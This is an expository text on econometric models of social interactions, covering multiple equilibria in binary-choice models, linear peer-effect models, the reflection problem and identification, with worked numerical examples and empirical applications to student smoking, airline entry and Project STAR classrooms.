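Volpe's condition for restoring stable equilibria is that a change of variables can make all influence in the model positive. The simplest case is an interaction matrix with no negative feedback, meaning that the signs of the links along any path from a type back to itself never multiply to a negative. A type that repels itself violates this, and so do the followers and trendsetters, whose two links have opposite signs. Two types that repel each other satisfy it, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and swapping the labels of one type's actions makes both links positive. With three types that all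 repel one another, no relabelling works, because at least two of them will be either both swapped or both left unchanged, and so will still repel each other.

The condition allows some negative feedback if people care enough about their own type. In one of Volpe's examples, responses are symmetric and each type is pulled towards its own average at least as strongly as it responds to all the other types combined. When the condition holds, a stable equilibrium almost always exists, and an unstable one is a sign that there are several stable ones.

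Negative influence also arises when people care about who else makes a choice. When two groups choose between schools, preferring a larger share of one group at a school means preferring a smaller share of the other. If each group prefers its own members' company, Volpe's condition holds and there is almost always a stable equilibrium. If instead all families prefer schools with higher-achieving pupils, and families of lower-achieving pupils respond strongly, there may be no stable equilibrium. As lower-achieving pupils move into a school, they reduce the share of higher-achieving pupils that attracted them, which can trigger an even larger movement back.

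### Two types that want to differ

Let two types of equal size each want to differ from the other and have no feelings about their own members. Both have β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, with J_12 = J_21 = −1, so that

m_1 = tanh(1.5(0.05 − m_2)),
m_2 = tanh(1.5(0.05 − m_1)).

There are three equilibria. The table also gives each type's expected utility from the log-sum formula.

| Equilibrium | Type 1 choosing +1 | Type 2 choosing +1 | Utility of type 1 | Utility of type 2 |
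|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 mostly at +1 | 94% | 8% | 0.938 | 0.876 |
| Both nearly even | 51.5% | 51.5% | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| Type 2 mostly at +1 | 8% | 94% | 0.876 | 0.938 |

The first and third are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. The shares of 94% and 8% match those of the drivers who kept switching roads. The drivers were one type responding to its own choices in the previous round, whereas here each type responds to the other, so both shares can occur at the same time.

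Volpe measures this kind of division by J_11 + J_22 − J_12 − J_21, the extent to which the two types together prefer matching their own members to matching the other type. It is 2 in this example. For two types with the same weights and no private preferences, equilibria with opposite majorities exist when β times half this number is above 1. The two school classes could also stay divided for this reason, because their pupils gave little weight to matching the other class, even though they had no wish to differ from it.

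Everyone in the example has a slight private preference for +1, but each type is better off in the equilibrium where most of its own members choose +1. Volpe shows that one equilibrium is best for every type when all influence is positive and all types privately favour the same action. In this example, however, a policy that moves the population from one stable equilibrium to the other helps one type and harms the other. Even a small subsidy shifts the two types' choices in opposite directions. Starting from the first equilibrium, raising h for type 2 from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the share of type 2 choosing +1 from 8% to 11% and lowers the share of type 1 choosing +1 from 94% to 92%.

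Volpe's example is a medical treatment such as a vaccine, which would benefit both types. But the welfare ranking depends on why people want to differ. Suppose the reason is free-riding, as with Schelling's parents. A vaccinated person is unaffected by the other type's choices, while an unvaccinated person is safer when more of the other type are vaccinated. Adding the other type's mean choice to everyone's utility represents this, and this level term changes nobody's behaviour. In the first equilibrium, where 94% of type 1 are vaccinated, type 1's utility is now 0.09 and type 2's is 1.75. The types still conflict, but each now prefers the equilibrium in which the other gets vaccinated.

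## Continuous actions and linear responses

The tipping points and sudden jumps described so far arise when people must choose one of two actions. A student who decides how many hours to study, rather than just whether to study, can adjust a little when friends do. With the same kind of quadratic utility, a population of such students has a single equilibrium.

Blume, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Linear Social Interactions Models*, set out a general version. Agent i chooses any number ω_i to maximise

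(γx_i + δΣ_j c_ijx_j + z_i)ω_i − ½ω_i² − (φ/2)(ω_i − Σ_j a_ijω_j)².

The first bracket contains the private benefit of each unit of action. It depends on x_i, a characteristic everyone can see, such as family income, and on z_i, which only agent i knows and which replaces the preference shock. The term with δ is the contextual effect, a weighted average of other people's characteristics. The term −½ω_i² reduces utility at an increasing rate as the action grows, and the last term is the conformity effect, whose strength is φ.

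The weights a_ij are never negative and add up to 1 for anyone who has peers, so Σ_j a_ijω_j is a weighted average of the peers' actions. Giving all the other members of a group the same weight produces the linear-in-means model. A researcher can also give a close friend more weight than an acquaintance, for example three times as much.

Everyone chooses at the same time, so each agent responds to the actions they expect from others. Setting the derivative with respect to ω_i to zero gives

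ω_i = [γx_i + δΣ_j c_ijx_j + z_i + φΣ_j a_ijE(ω_j)]/(1 + φ),

where E(ω_j) is the action that i expects from j. The best response is a compromise between what the agent would do alone and what the peers do on average. With φ = 1, it lies halfway between the two. A rise of 1 in the peers' expected average raises the agent's action by φ/(1 + φ), which is below 1 however much the agent wants to conform.

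### The equilibrium and its inverse matrix

Suppose that the private characteristics z average zero and are independent of one another and of the public ones. Taking expectations on both sides of the best response leaves one linear equation per person. Write A and C for the matrices of the weights a_ij and c_ij, and I for the identity matrix. The solution is

E(ω) = [1/(1 + φ)] (I − [φ/(1 + φ)]A)⁻¹ (γI + δC)x,

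and each person's actual action differs from this by z_i/(1 + φ). Blume and colleagues prove that it is the only Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

The inverse matrix adds up influence along chains of every length. It equals I + [φ/(1 + φ)]A + [φ/(1 + φ)]²A² + …, where each term covers chains one person longer than the last. Because multiplying by A only takes averages and φ/(1 + φ) is below 1, the terms shrink geometrically and the sum is finite.

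For example, let three people stand in a line, with φ = 1, γ = 1 and no contextual effect. The people at the ends respond only to the middle one, who gives each of them half the weight. The expected actions then satisfy

ω_1 = (x_1 + ω_2)/2,
ω_2 = [x_2 + (ω_1 + ω_3)/2]/2,
ω_3 = (x_3 + ω_2)/2.

The table gives the change in each person's action when someone's characteristic rises by 1.

| Whose characteristic rises | First person | Middle person | Last person | Total |
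|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| Middle person's | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Everyone's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the first person would do 0.5 more if the others' actions stayed fixed. The remaining 0.083 arises because the middle person responds to the first person, who then responds in turn. The middle person's characteristic has a larger total effect because the other two respond to the middle person's action and to no one else's.

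If everyone's characteristic rises by 1, everyone's action rises by 1, as it would without social influence. Conformity reduces a person's response only when the rest of the group doesn't change with them. The social multiplier is still 2, because each person's action would rise by only 0.5 if expectations were held fixed.

A change in a private characteristic affects only that person's action. If z_1 rises by 1, the first person does 0.5 more and the others act as before, because they don't know about the change. Under complete information, it would spread to the others just as a change in x_1 does. There would still be only one equilibrium, whereas complete information could create many in the binary game.

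Private characteristics may also be correlated, for instance when two pupils have the same good teacher. An agent's own z is then evidence about other agents' z. Suppose φ = 1 and each of two friends expects the other's z to be half their own. When their own z rises by 1, each raises their action by 0.667, instead of the 0.5 they would choose without the correlation, because they expect the friend to do more too.

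### Conformity or complementarity

Peers can also affect the payoff from effort itself. A student may learn more from an hour's work when classmates work hard. Blume and colleagues represent this by replacing the conformity term with φω_iΣ_j a_ijω_j, a strategic complementarity that corresponds to proportional spillovers in the binary model. The best response becomes

ω_i = γx_i + δΣ_j c_ijx_j + z_i + φΣ_j a_ijE(ω_j).

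An agent now responds to the peers' average with the full strength φ, so the chains of influence have a finite sum only if φ is below 1. Blume and colleagues show that a unique equilibrium exists for 0 ≤ φ < 1, and note that researchers rule out larger values by assumption.

With φ = 0.5 and γ = 1, every number in the table doubles. A shared rise of 1 in everyone's characteristic now raises everyone's action by 2, so complementarity amplifies a shared change, whereas conformity leaves its size the same. But a researcher who sees only actions and characteristics cannot tell the two apart, because conformity with φ = 1 and γ = 1 produces the same behaviour as complementarity with φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, provided that δ and the private characteristics are halved as well. With choices coded −1 and +1, the two forms matched without this rescaling. In the abstract of their 2020 survey, Bramoullé,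 Djebbari and Fortin conclude that data on peer effects do not usually identify the underlying preferences.

Coralio Ballester, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou studied the complementarity version in *Who's Who in Networks* (2006), in which people respond to the sum of their neighbours' actions. In the line of three, if everyone has a private incentive of 1 and each neighbour has a weight of 0.5, the people at the ends choose 3 and the middle person chooses 4. These numbers are their Katz-Bonacich centralities, which count every route through the network that starts from a given person, with each additional link halving the route's weight.

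Removing the middle person would cut the total action from 10 to 2, while removing a person at either end would cut it to 4. The middle person is therefore what Ballester and colleagues call the key player, the person whose removal reduces the total action the most. If people responded to the average of their neighbours' actions instead, all three would choose 2, regardless of position.

### Why two actions bring back several equilibria

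When people have only two actions, they cannot choose a compromise between them. The squared terms that kept the continuous response below one-for-one cancel when a person compares the two actions, and the average follows the S-shaped response curve, which can be steep in the middle. With β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0, a rise in the expected average from 0 to 0.1 raises the actual average by about 0.15. In the continuous game with φ = 1, the same rise in the peers' average raises each person's action by 0.05.

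Limits on a continuous action can have the same effect. Suppose two friends each choose a number between 0 and 10, with a complementarity of φ = 1.2 and a private incentive of −1. Each wants to choose −1 plus 1.2 times the friend's action, or the nearest limit if that number is out of range. In equilibrium, both choose 0, both choose 5 or both choose 10. Without the limits, only 5 would be an equilibrium. That equilibrium is a tipping point, because each round of responses makes a small deviation from it 20% larger.

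In this example the response is flat at 0, then steep, then flat at 10, which is a crude version of the S-shaped curve. Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2014) study positive influence when actions have an upper limit, and prove that the equilibrium is unique whenever the response is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as others do more.

Games in which actions are substitutes can also have several equilibria. If actions cannot fall below zero and each of two friends wants to choose 1 minus 1.5 times the other's action, either one can choose 1 while the other chooses 0, or both can choose 0.4. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) found that equilibria in a large class of network games depend on a single number, the network's lowest eigenvalue, which measures how much the network amplifies people's actions.

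### Binary choices with a linear response

One distribution of shocks straightens out the S. In their work on binary outcomes, Boucher and Bramoullé code the choices as 0 and 1 and write P_i for the probability that agent i chooses 1. The agent does so when

f_i − ½ + Σ_j b_ijP_j + e_i ≥ 0,

where f_i is the private incentive, b_ij is the influence of j on i, and e_i is a shock that only agent i knows. Suppose that e_i is uniform between −½ and ½, so that every value in this range is equally likely. The probability that e_i exceeds a cut-off c in the range is ½ − c, and the cut-off here is ½ − f_i − Σ_j b_ijP_j. Therefore

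P_i = f_i + Σ_j b_ijP_j.

This has the same form as the best response in the continuous game, with probabilities in place of actions.

Boucher and Bramoullé also prove the converse. Suppose shocks are independent across people and of everything the researcher observes. Then the linear model is an equilibrium for all possible incentives and weights only if the shocks are identically and uniformly distributed, because no other distribution has a straight line as its cumulative distribution function. They credit James Heckman and Thomas MaCurdy (1985) with first showing that linear equations for interacting people are compatible with binary outcomes. Boucher and Bramoullé's paper circulated in 2020, and Université Laval's *Département d'économique* (2025) lists it among its new publications, in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*.

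The straight line holds only for probabilities between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is unique if the absolute values of the weights on each person sum to less than 1, but stronger influence can produce other equilibria with probabilities of 0 or 1. In the paper's example, two people have f = −1 and b = 3. The linear equation has one solution, P = ½, but both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 are also equilibria. The linear solution is the tipping point between them. Raising f to −0.9 makes choosing 1 more attractive to both people, yet lowers this solution to 0.45.

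Under complete information, many kinds of shock are compatible with the linear model. If the shocks are dispersed enough, everyone has a best action whatever the others do, so the equilibrium is unique, but nobody responds to anyone else's choice. In Boucher and Bramoullé's example of such shocks, the chance of a strong push towards 1 is P_i, which depends on other people's characteristics. Apparent peer influence would then come from how the shocks are distributed, and changing one friend's behaviour would not affect the other's.

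### Smoking and airlines, estimated with straight lines

The linear model makes it easy to control for unobserved differences between groups. If each grade in each school has its own intercept, subtracting the grade's average from every variable removes the intercept and anything else that affects all pupils in that grade equally. Subtracting averages does not remove the intercepts in a logit model, and estimating hundreds of them can bias the other estimates.

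Boucher and Bramoullé used this method on the data from Lee, Li and Lin's study of smoking, which cover 74,783 American students in 127 schools. About 23% of the students smoked. The estimated effect of friends' smoking was 0.608 without group intercepts and 0.568 with an intercept for each of the 532 school grades, with a standard error of about 0.06 in both cases. Factors shared by students in the same grade therefore seem to explain little of the estimate.

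They call this result remarkably similar to the 0.666 in the original study, but the two numbers are on different scales. In the linear model, a student whose friends all smoke is 57 percentage points more likely to smoke than a similar student whose friends all abstain. In the logit model, as Boucher and Bramoullé write it, the same difference adds 0.666 to the log odds, which would raise a 20% chance of smoking to about 33%. Both estimated effects are positive and statistically significant, but they differ in size.

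Friends influence each other, so a simple comparison could not separate a student's effect on friends from the friends' effect on the student. Boucher and Bramoullé therefore used the characteristics of friends' friends as instruments, variables assumed to affect a student's smoking only through the friends. They had 17 instruments for one coefficient, so they could test whether the instruments all gave consistent estimates. The test statistic was 60.4, whereas a value above 32 would occur less than 1% of the time if the model and all the instruments were valid. Some of these characteristics may affect students other than through their friends, or the relationship may not be linear.

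The airline data give a more mixed result. In the simplest model, where every airline has the same effect on the others, one airline's presence on a route raised another's probability of serving it by 9.8 percentage points, or by 8.0 points with a separate intercept for each airline. Only the version with airline intercepts passed the test of the instruments, and it did so comfortably. When Boucher and Bramoullé let each airline have its own effect, the estimates with airline intercepts ranged from 6 to 13 points, but the model failed the test.

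An airline normally earns less on a route when a rival flies it too, so a positive effect on entry is hard to believe. More likely, some routes attract several airlines for reasons missing from the data. Separate intercepts for each route would remove such differences, but the data could then show only how the airlines' effects rank (given a mild assumption about their signs), not their size or sign. The linear model with airline intercepts forecast better than Ciliberto and Tamer's model, correctly predicting the exact set of airlines on 43% of routes compared with 33%, but a model can forecast well by picking up the popularity of a route.

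### What the linear model gives up

Boucher and Bramoullé present the linear model as a benchmark and do not claim that it best describes all binary data. They argue that controlling for unobserved differences may matter more than multiple equilibria in some settings. The linear model's coefficients can also be useful when the model is only an approximation. In *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2025) confirm that under certain conditions the coefficients correspond to average partial effects, the average changes in probability when a variable changes.

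Predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1 are one sign of a problem with the model. They occurred for about 3 to 4% of the students, but for 15 to 22% of the airline observations. Boucher and Bramoullé also check that their estimates satisfy the condition for a unique equilibrium. The smoking estimate of 0.568 and the combined effect of an airline's five rivals are both below 1.

That check can miss multiple equilibria, because the response curve has a slope below 1 at every stable equilibrium. In the example with β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, the slope is 0.32 at the upper equilibrium and 0.49 at the lower one. A researcher who compared pupils within schools at either equilibrium would estimate moderate influence and might wrongly conclude that no other equilibrium existed.

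The mistake would matter for a large policy change. A straight line fitted at the lower equilibrium would imply that raising h from 0.05 to 0.14 increases the share choosing +1 from 9% to about 13%. But the lower equilibrium disappears before h reaches 0.14, so the share would eventually reach 96%. The linear model is reasonable for predicting the effect of a small change near observed behaviour, but a school cannot use it to tell whether a tipping point is close.

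### Whether people follow the average

Linear models also assume that people respond to the average of their peers. Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, replace it with the norm

(Σ_j a_ijω_j^p)^(1/p),

where p determines which peers matter most. The norm is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the highest action among the peers as p rises and the lowest as p falls. If three friends have grades of 2, 3 and 4, the norm is 3 for p = 1, about 3.3 for p = 3.9 and almost 4 for p = 372.

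An agent's best response is now a curved function of the peers' actions, but there is still only one equilibrium, so curvature alone is not enough to produce several. Suppose there were two, and that the person with the largest proportional difference between them did twice as much in the first as in the second. Nobody else would do more than twice as much, so this person's norm would be at most twice as high. The private incentive would be the same in both, so the person's action would be less than twice as high, a contradiction. The same argument works for any ratio above 1.

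Boucher and colleagues estimated the model with 1994–95 survey data on more than 70,000 American students in 134 schools, each of whom named up to ten friends. The model includes both spillovers and conformity, and the two coefficients add up to the student's response to the norm. The table shows results for eight of the ten activities.

| Activity | Spillovers | Conformity | p |
|---|---|---|---|
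| Grades | 0.32 | 0.06 | 372 |
| Exercise | 0.21 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 | 3.9 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Risky behaviour | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Smoking | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Trouble at school | 0.19 | 0.11 | −386 |

For grades, the friend with the highest marks is almost the only one who matters, and nearly all of the influence comes from spillovers. For trouble at school, the best-behaved friend matters most. Risky behaviour is the only one of the ten activities for which the data do not reject the ordinary average.

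Some of the rejections make little practical difference. The estimate of p for smoking is 0.7, which gives a norm of 2.97 instead of 3 when friends are at levels 2, 3 and 4, although the gap is larger when friends differ more. The results for fighting are unclear. According to the article's text, the influence comes from the friends who fight least, but the p of 73.5 in its table would mean it comes from those who fight most.

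To separate conformity from spillovers, Boucher and colleagues compared students who had friends with the 14 to 15% who named none. In their model, a student without friends has no norm to follow, so they respond fully to their own characteristics. Conformity weakens this response in everyone else. The coefficient of 0.65 for smoking means that students with friends respond to their own characteristics only 35% as strongly as students without friends.

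The comparison assumes that characteristics such as age or a mother's education would otherwise matter equally for isolated students and others. Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption. An isolated student may have fewer occasions to drink, whatever their background. They therefore also estimated p without the isolated students, and state that the results reject the ordinary average for every activity. Their figures do not support this for smoking, where p is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.16, or for drinking, where p moves from 0.4 to 4.3 with a standard error of 3.2. The evidence against the average remains strong for grades, self-esteem and trouble at school.

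The choice of norm affects who should receive a subsidy. Boucher and colleagues simulated the payments that would lead students to the outcome with the highest total utility. For grades, a planner who assumed that students follow the average would give nearly everyone a similar subsidy. With the estimated norm, many students should receive nothing, because they are nobody's highest-achieving friend and their marks don't affect others. The largest subsidies go to the best students in groups of friends with very low marks, since raising the best mark in such a group raises the norm for the others.

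## Separating peer influence from shared circumstances

The subsidies in that simulation raise other students' marks only if friends influence one another. Friends may also get similar marks because they have the same teacher, or because able students choose one another as friends.

Blume and colleagues illustrate the problem using high-school graduation rates, which are lower in poor American neighbourhoods. Poor parents may have less to spend on education and pass on fewer of the skills that help at school. Adults in the neighbourhood may be discouraging role models if their own schooling has brought them little income. Students may copy classmates who drop out. The schools may also be worse in ways the data do not record.

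When students copy their classmates, they are influenced by their classmates' choices, which is the effect J measures. Discouraging role models are a contextual effect. The remaining explanations involve no influence between students. Researchers can usually observe parents' income, but unmeasured skills and school quality are correlated unobserved factors, which make students in the same place behave alike.

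Only influence through choices creates a social multiplier. A tutoring scheme might persuade ten students to stay at school. Others will follow if students copy one another, but not if they are dropping out only because their schools are bad.

### The reflection problem

In the linear-in-means model, where the action is a quantity such as hours of study, person i in group g chooses

ω_i = k + cx_i + dy_g + Jm_g + ε_i.

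Here x_i is a personal characteristic such as family income, y_g is a group characteristic with a contextual effect d, and m_g is the group's expected average action. Averaging over a large group gives m_g = k + cx̄_g + dy_g + Jm_g, where x̄_g is the average of x. Therefore

m_g = (k + cx̄_g + dy_g)/(1 − J).

Now suppose, as Charles Manski did in 1993, that the contextual effect comes from the average of the same characteristic, so that y_g = x̄_g. The average action is then an exact linear function of x̄_g, and substituting it into the first equation gives

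ω_i = k/(1 − J) + cx_i + [(d + Jc)/(1 − J)]x̄_g + ε_i.

We can estimate only three numbers from the data, but the model has four unknowns. With c = 1, the values k = 1, d = 1 and J = 0 give ω_i = 1 + x_i + x̄_g + ε_i, and so do k = 0.5, d = 0 and J = 0.5. In the first case classmates affect a student only through their family income, and in the second only through their hours of study. Manski called this the reflection problem, because average behaviour may merely reflect the group's average characteristics.

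For some policies the difference is unimportant. Raising everyone's x by 1 raises the average action by 2 in both cases. But it matters when a tutor directly adds one hour of study for half the class. If J = 0, the other half study no more than before. If J = 0.5, they study half an hour more, and the tutored students study one and a half hours more.

Kline and Tamer explain the problem by comparing the number of measurable effects with the number of parameters. If everyone in a group influences everyone else equally, each of K characteristics has two measurable effects, one on the person who has it and one on each other member. These 2K effects depend on 2K + 1 parameters, so they are too few to determine every parameter.

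One solution is to find a personal characteristic whose group average has no direct effect on an individual's choice. For example, a student's illness might reduce their own hours of study, while classmates' illnesses affect those hours only by changing how much the classmates study.

Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin proposed another approach in 2009, which uses the characteristics of friends' friends as instruments. Boucher and Bramoullé applied it to smoking. The method needs pairs of people who are linked only through a shared friend, but friends of friends are often friends too, which leaves fewer such pairs. In *Who Matters to Whom*, Tchuente (2026) warns that these instruments can become weak in tightly clustered networks.

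Groups of different sizes can also help, because each member has more weight in a small group. Kline and Tamer note that this approach requires the same parameters to apply at every size, and that the estimates may be imprecise if all the groups are large.

### Why binary choice is different

With two actions, the equation for the group average becomes

m_g = the average over members of tanh(β(k + cx_i + dy_g + Jm_g)).

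The average choice must stay between −1 and +1 however large y_g becomes, so it cannot be a linear function of y_g over an unlimited range. A researcher can therefore distinguish the effect of the average choice from the effect of y_g.

Let β = 1 and J = 0.5, and suppose that the members of each group are alike. The part of the incentive that does not depend on others' choices, k + cx_i + dy_g, rises by 0.5 from each group to the next.

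| Incentive apart from others' choices | Share choosing +1 | Log odds | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 95% | 2.90 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 3.96 | 1.07 |

Without social influence, the log odds would rise by the same amount at each step. Here they rise by 0.48 more in the first step than in the second, and so does the mean choice, m. Since the log odds contain the term 2βJm, 2βJ must equal 1. In a linear model the mean would rise equally at each step, so this comparison could not determine 2βJ.

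A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. In 2001 Brock and Durlauf proved that, under certain conditions, the binary model's parameters are identified up to a common scale, since choices determine the product βJ but not β and J separately. The result still holds when there are several equilibria, because the equation holds at whichever one a group is in.

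### What the proof requires

Brock and Durlauf's 2001 proof assumes that the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks, and a wrong assumption can distort the estimate of J. Suppose that nobody influences anyone, the shocks are normal, and equal steps in the incentive produce shares of 50%, 84% and 98%. A researcher who believed that the shocks were logistic with β = 1 would see the log odds rise by 1.67 and then by 2.09, and conclude that J was about −0.5. In 2007 Brock and Durlauf showed that researchers don't need to know the distribution in advance if personal characteristics vary continuously and without limit within at least one group. People in that group face the same social influence, so comparing them reveals the shape of the distribution, but few surveys contain a characteristic that varies so widely.

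Groups' characteristics must also vary widely. If the incentives in the table were 0, 0.05 and 0.1, the shares would be 50%, 55% and 60%. A model with no social influence could match the first and last exactly and miss the middle one by only 0.05 percentage points. Even in a group of a million people, chance alone moves the share by that much. The reflection problem in effect returns, although J is still identified in theory.

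The proof also assumes that a person's shock is unrelated to their group, which rules out self-selection. This assumption fails for schools if ambitious parents choose those with good results. Students at schools with higher average results are then more ambitious, and because the survey does not measure ambition, its effect looks like peer influence.

Finally, the researcher has to know which people influence one another. Suppose a school has two separate classes, both with β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, and 94% of one class and 9% of the other choose +1. The school average is about 52%, close to the 54% that would result if students ignored one another, so a researcher who treated the school as the group could miss a strong influence within each class.

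### How much rests on functional form

This kind of identification is open to the objection that it comes from the shape of the equations. A model with no social influence fits the shares in the table equally well if the effect of the group characteristic tapers off, so that the incentives are 0, 0.84, 1.45 and 1.98. Economic theory rarely determines whether the effect of neighbourhood income is linear.

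Blume and colleagues reply that the bound on m does not depend on any functional form, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. They are right, but the bound helps only if some groups come close to it. With the uniform shocks of Boucher and Bramoullé's linear model, the average choice is linear in group characteristics as long as everyone's probability stays between 0 and 1, so the reflection problem fully returns in that range.

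Their other reply is about plausibility. Neighbourhoods could be so segregated that their income ranges never overlap. If average neighbourhood income then affected graduation and a family's own income did not, family income alone could still explain the same data, but only if its effect jumped at exactly the incomes that separate one neighbourhood from the next. Blume and colleagues find a linear model more believable than one with such jumps. They add that experiments also rest on assumptions that theory does not supply, and that readers should believe an estimate only as far as they believe its identifying assumptions.

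The argument from plausibility works well against a function with oddly placed jumps, but it is much weaker against an effect that tapers off, because such effects are common. An estimate of J that depends on curvature alone therefore deserves less confidence than one that also uses random assignment or a convincing instrument.

Blume and colleagues also think that evidence from outside econometrics can be more persuasive than existing statistical studies. They cite Young and Burke's finding that farm tenancy contracts in Illinois cluster around a few simple fractions, although theory predicts no such clustering.

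### Unobserved group effects and what multiple equilibria reveal

All of this assumes that the data include everything that members of a group have in common. Brock and Durlauf's 2007 paper adds an unobserved group effect α_g to the incentive, which becomes

k + cx_i + dy_g + Jm_g + α_g.

If α_g can take any value, J is no longer identified. A model with J = 0 and a group effect of α_g + Jm_g gives everyone the same incentives as the original model, and therefore produces the same choices. In the usual example, a group effect of 0.886 could explain why 94% of pupils choose +1 at one school, and a group effect of −0.819 could explain why 9% do at the other, without any influence between pupils.

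Data from several years can solve the problem if the unobserved school effect, α_g, is constant. Comparing each school with itself over time removes α_g, which leaves J and the effects of changing characteristics identified. The comparison would not remove the effect of a head teacher who arrives during the study.

With data from a single year, Brock and Durlauf look for patterns that only social influence could produce. One is a reversal, in which groups with more favourable observed characteristics have a lower average choice. Suppose schools with h = 0.05 are at the lower equilibrium, where 9% choose +1, while schools with h = 0 are at the upper one, where 93% do. If schools with better observed characteristics also tend to have better unobserved ones, unobserved effects cannot explain the reversal, so it must come from multiple equilibria, which require a large positive J.

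The same reasoning can allow for self-selection. Suppose abler students tend to end up with better teachers. Ability and teaching should then both raise results in the better teachers' classes, so if these classes do worse on average, they must have settled on a worse equilibrium. The inference fails if a district sends its best teachers to struggling students, since those classes could do worse without any peer influence.

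The other pattern is a distribution of group averages with several peaks. Suppose many groups have the same observed characteristics, and their unobserved effects have a single-peaked distribution. Blume and colleagues state that the distribution of group averages then has one peak if J is zero and several if J is large enough to create multiple equilibria.

The first half of this result needs a qualification, because shares bunch together near 0% and 100%. If J = 0, β = 1 and the incentive is normally distributed across groups with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the distribution of shares has peaks near 2% and 98%. Log odds are safer to examine, since in this case their distribution keeps a single peak. Strong influence also leaves a gap in the middle of the range of shares. With β = 1.5 and J = 1, no group whose members all have the same incentive has a stable equilibrium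 between 21% and 79%.

Multiple equilibria are evidence of social influence, but they show only that its strength, J, is large, not its exact value. A single equilibrium can occur with weak influence or none, so it does not show that people ignore one another.

### Comparing boys and girls in the same class

Volpe takes a different approach to unobserved group effects, which is to compare types of people within a group. Code the choices as 0 and 1, and let s_b and s_g be the expected shares of boys and girls in a class who choose 1. With logistic shocks, the log odds for each gender are

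boys: h_b + α + J_bb s_b + J_bg s_g,
girls: h_g + α + J_gb s_b + J_gg s_g,

where J_bg is the influence of girls on boys and α is the effect of everything the class has in common. Subtracting the second line from the first removes α:

(h_b − h_g) + (J_bb − J_gb)s_b + (J_bg − J_gg)s_g.

A researcher with data on many classes can estimate the three differences in brackets without measuring teacher quality or anything else that affects both genders equally.

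The method recovers only differences between the strengths of influence, so it can't show how strong any of them is. If boys and girls all influenced one another equally, the differences would be zero whether the common strength was 0 or 3. The method also depends on α being the same for both genders. A teacher who is especially good with boys raises the results of all the boys in the class relative to the girls, which looks the same as boys influencing one another.

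### Expected averages and actual averages

Even without unobserved group effects, measurement is a problem because people in Brock and Durlauf's model respond to the average choice they expect, but the data contain the average that occurred. The two differ by chance in any finite group, and researchers have commonly used the observed average in place of the expected one.

In a group of 100, everyone expects 90% to choose +1, so that m = 0.8, and 93% happen to do so. A researcher estimating J by least squares would regress artanh of the observed average on the observed average itself, along with group characteristics. The chance deviation raises the average by 0.06 and its artanh by 0.19, a slope of about 3 that does not come from peer influence. Because the same error enters both the outcome and the explanatory variable, it can push the estimate up, whereas an ordinary error in the explanatory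 variable alone would pull it towards zero.

In Volpe's calculations, least squares overstates a true J of 0.5 about fivefold in groups of 100 and twofold in groups of 500. The bias becomes small only at around 5,000 people per group. Adding more groups does not help, because each new group contains the same kind of error.

The remedy is to divide each group at random into two parts, A and B, and use the average in B as an instrument for the average in A. Chance deviations in the two parts are independent, so the averages are related only through the expectation that everyone shares. The researcher predicts the average in A from the average in B, then uses the prediction in place of the actual average when estimating J.

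The outcome also needs a correction, because artanh is curved and random errors do not cancel when one applies it to a noisy average. The resulting bias grows at a known rate as the sample shrinks, so one can remove most of it by calculating the outcome for part A and for a random half of part A, then subtracting the second from twice the first. In Volpe's simulations, even the simplest versions of this procedure left almost no bias.

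Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. In simulations with 250 groups of 100 people, the instrumental-variable estimate of J had an average standard error of 1.29, more than twice J's true value of 0.5. The average standard error fell to 0.64 with 1,000 groups and 0.29 with 5,000. The least-squares estimates were far more precise, but their 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

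The instrument is valid only if people respond to their expectations of one another's choices. If they see and respond to the actual choices, a chance deviation in one part of the group affects choices in the other part, and the two errors are no longer independent.

### Project STAR

Volpe first applied the method to Project STAR, an experiment that began in 1985 in 79 public schools in Tennessee. Each school randomly assigned its kindergarten pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, large classes of 22 to 25, or large classes with a teacher's aide. There were 6,325 pupils in 325 classes. Random assignment meant that pupils could not choose their class within a school, and Volpe controlled for differences between schools.

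The outcome is whether a pupil scored in the top half of the state at the end of the year. In the model, pupils choose how much effort to make, and their preferred effort depends on how well they expect the boys and girls in the class to do. The table gives the estimates with school controls, with standard errors in brackets.

| Difference | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Boys' influence on boys minus their influence on girls | 4.76 (0.76) | 4.98 (0.55) |
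| Girls' influence on girls minus their influence on boys | 4.79 (1.07) | 4.69 (0.81) |
| Boys' private incentive minus girls' | 0.08 (0.20) | 0.02 (0.29) |

Students respond more to classmates of their own gender. If the expected share of boys in the top half for maths rises by ten percentage points, boys' log odds of being in the top half rise by 0.48 more than girls'. If girls did not respond at all, a boy's chance would rise from 50% to about 62%. A programme that helped boys would therefore do much more for other boys than for girls.

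These effects are very large. With choices coded 0 and 1, feedback can divide two types once such differences exceed 4. Taken literally, the estimates for maths imply that in an otherwise average class, an equal chance of reaching the top half for boys and girls would be unstable. The class would move towards a state where about 82% of one gender and 18% of the other were in the top half. The estimates are no more than one standard error above 4, so the data do not establish this instability, but the implication is a reason to look for other explanations.

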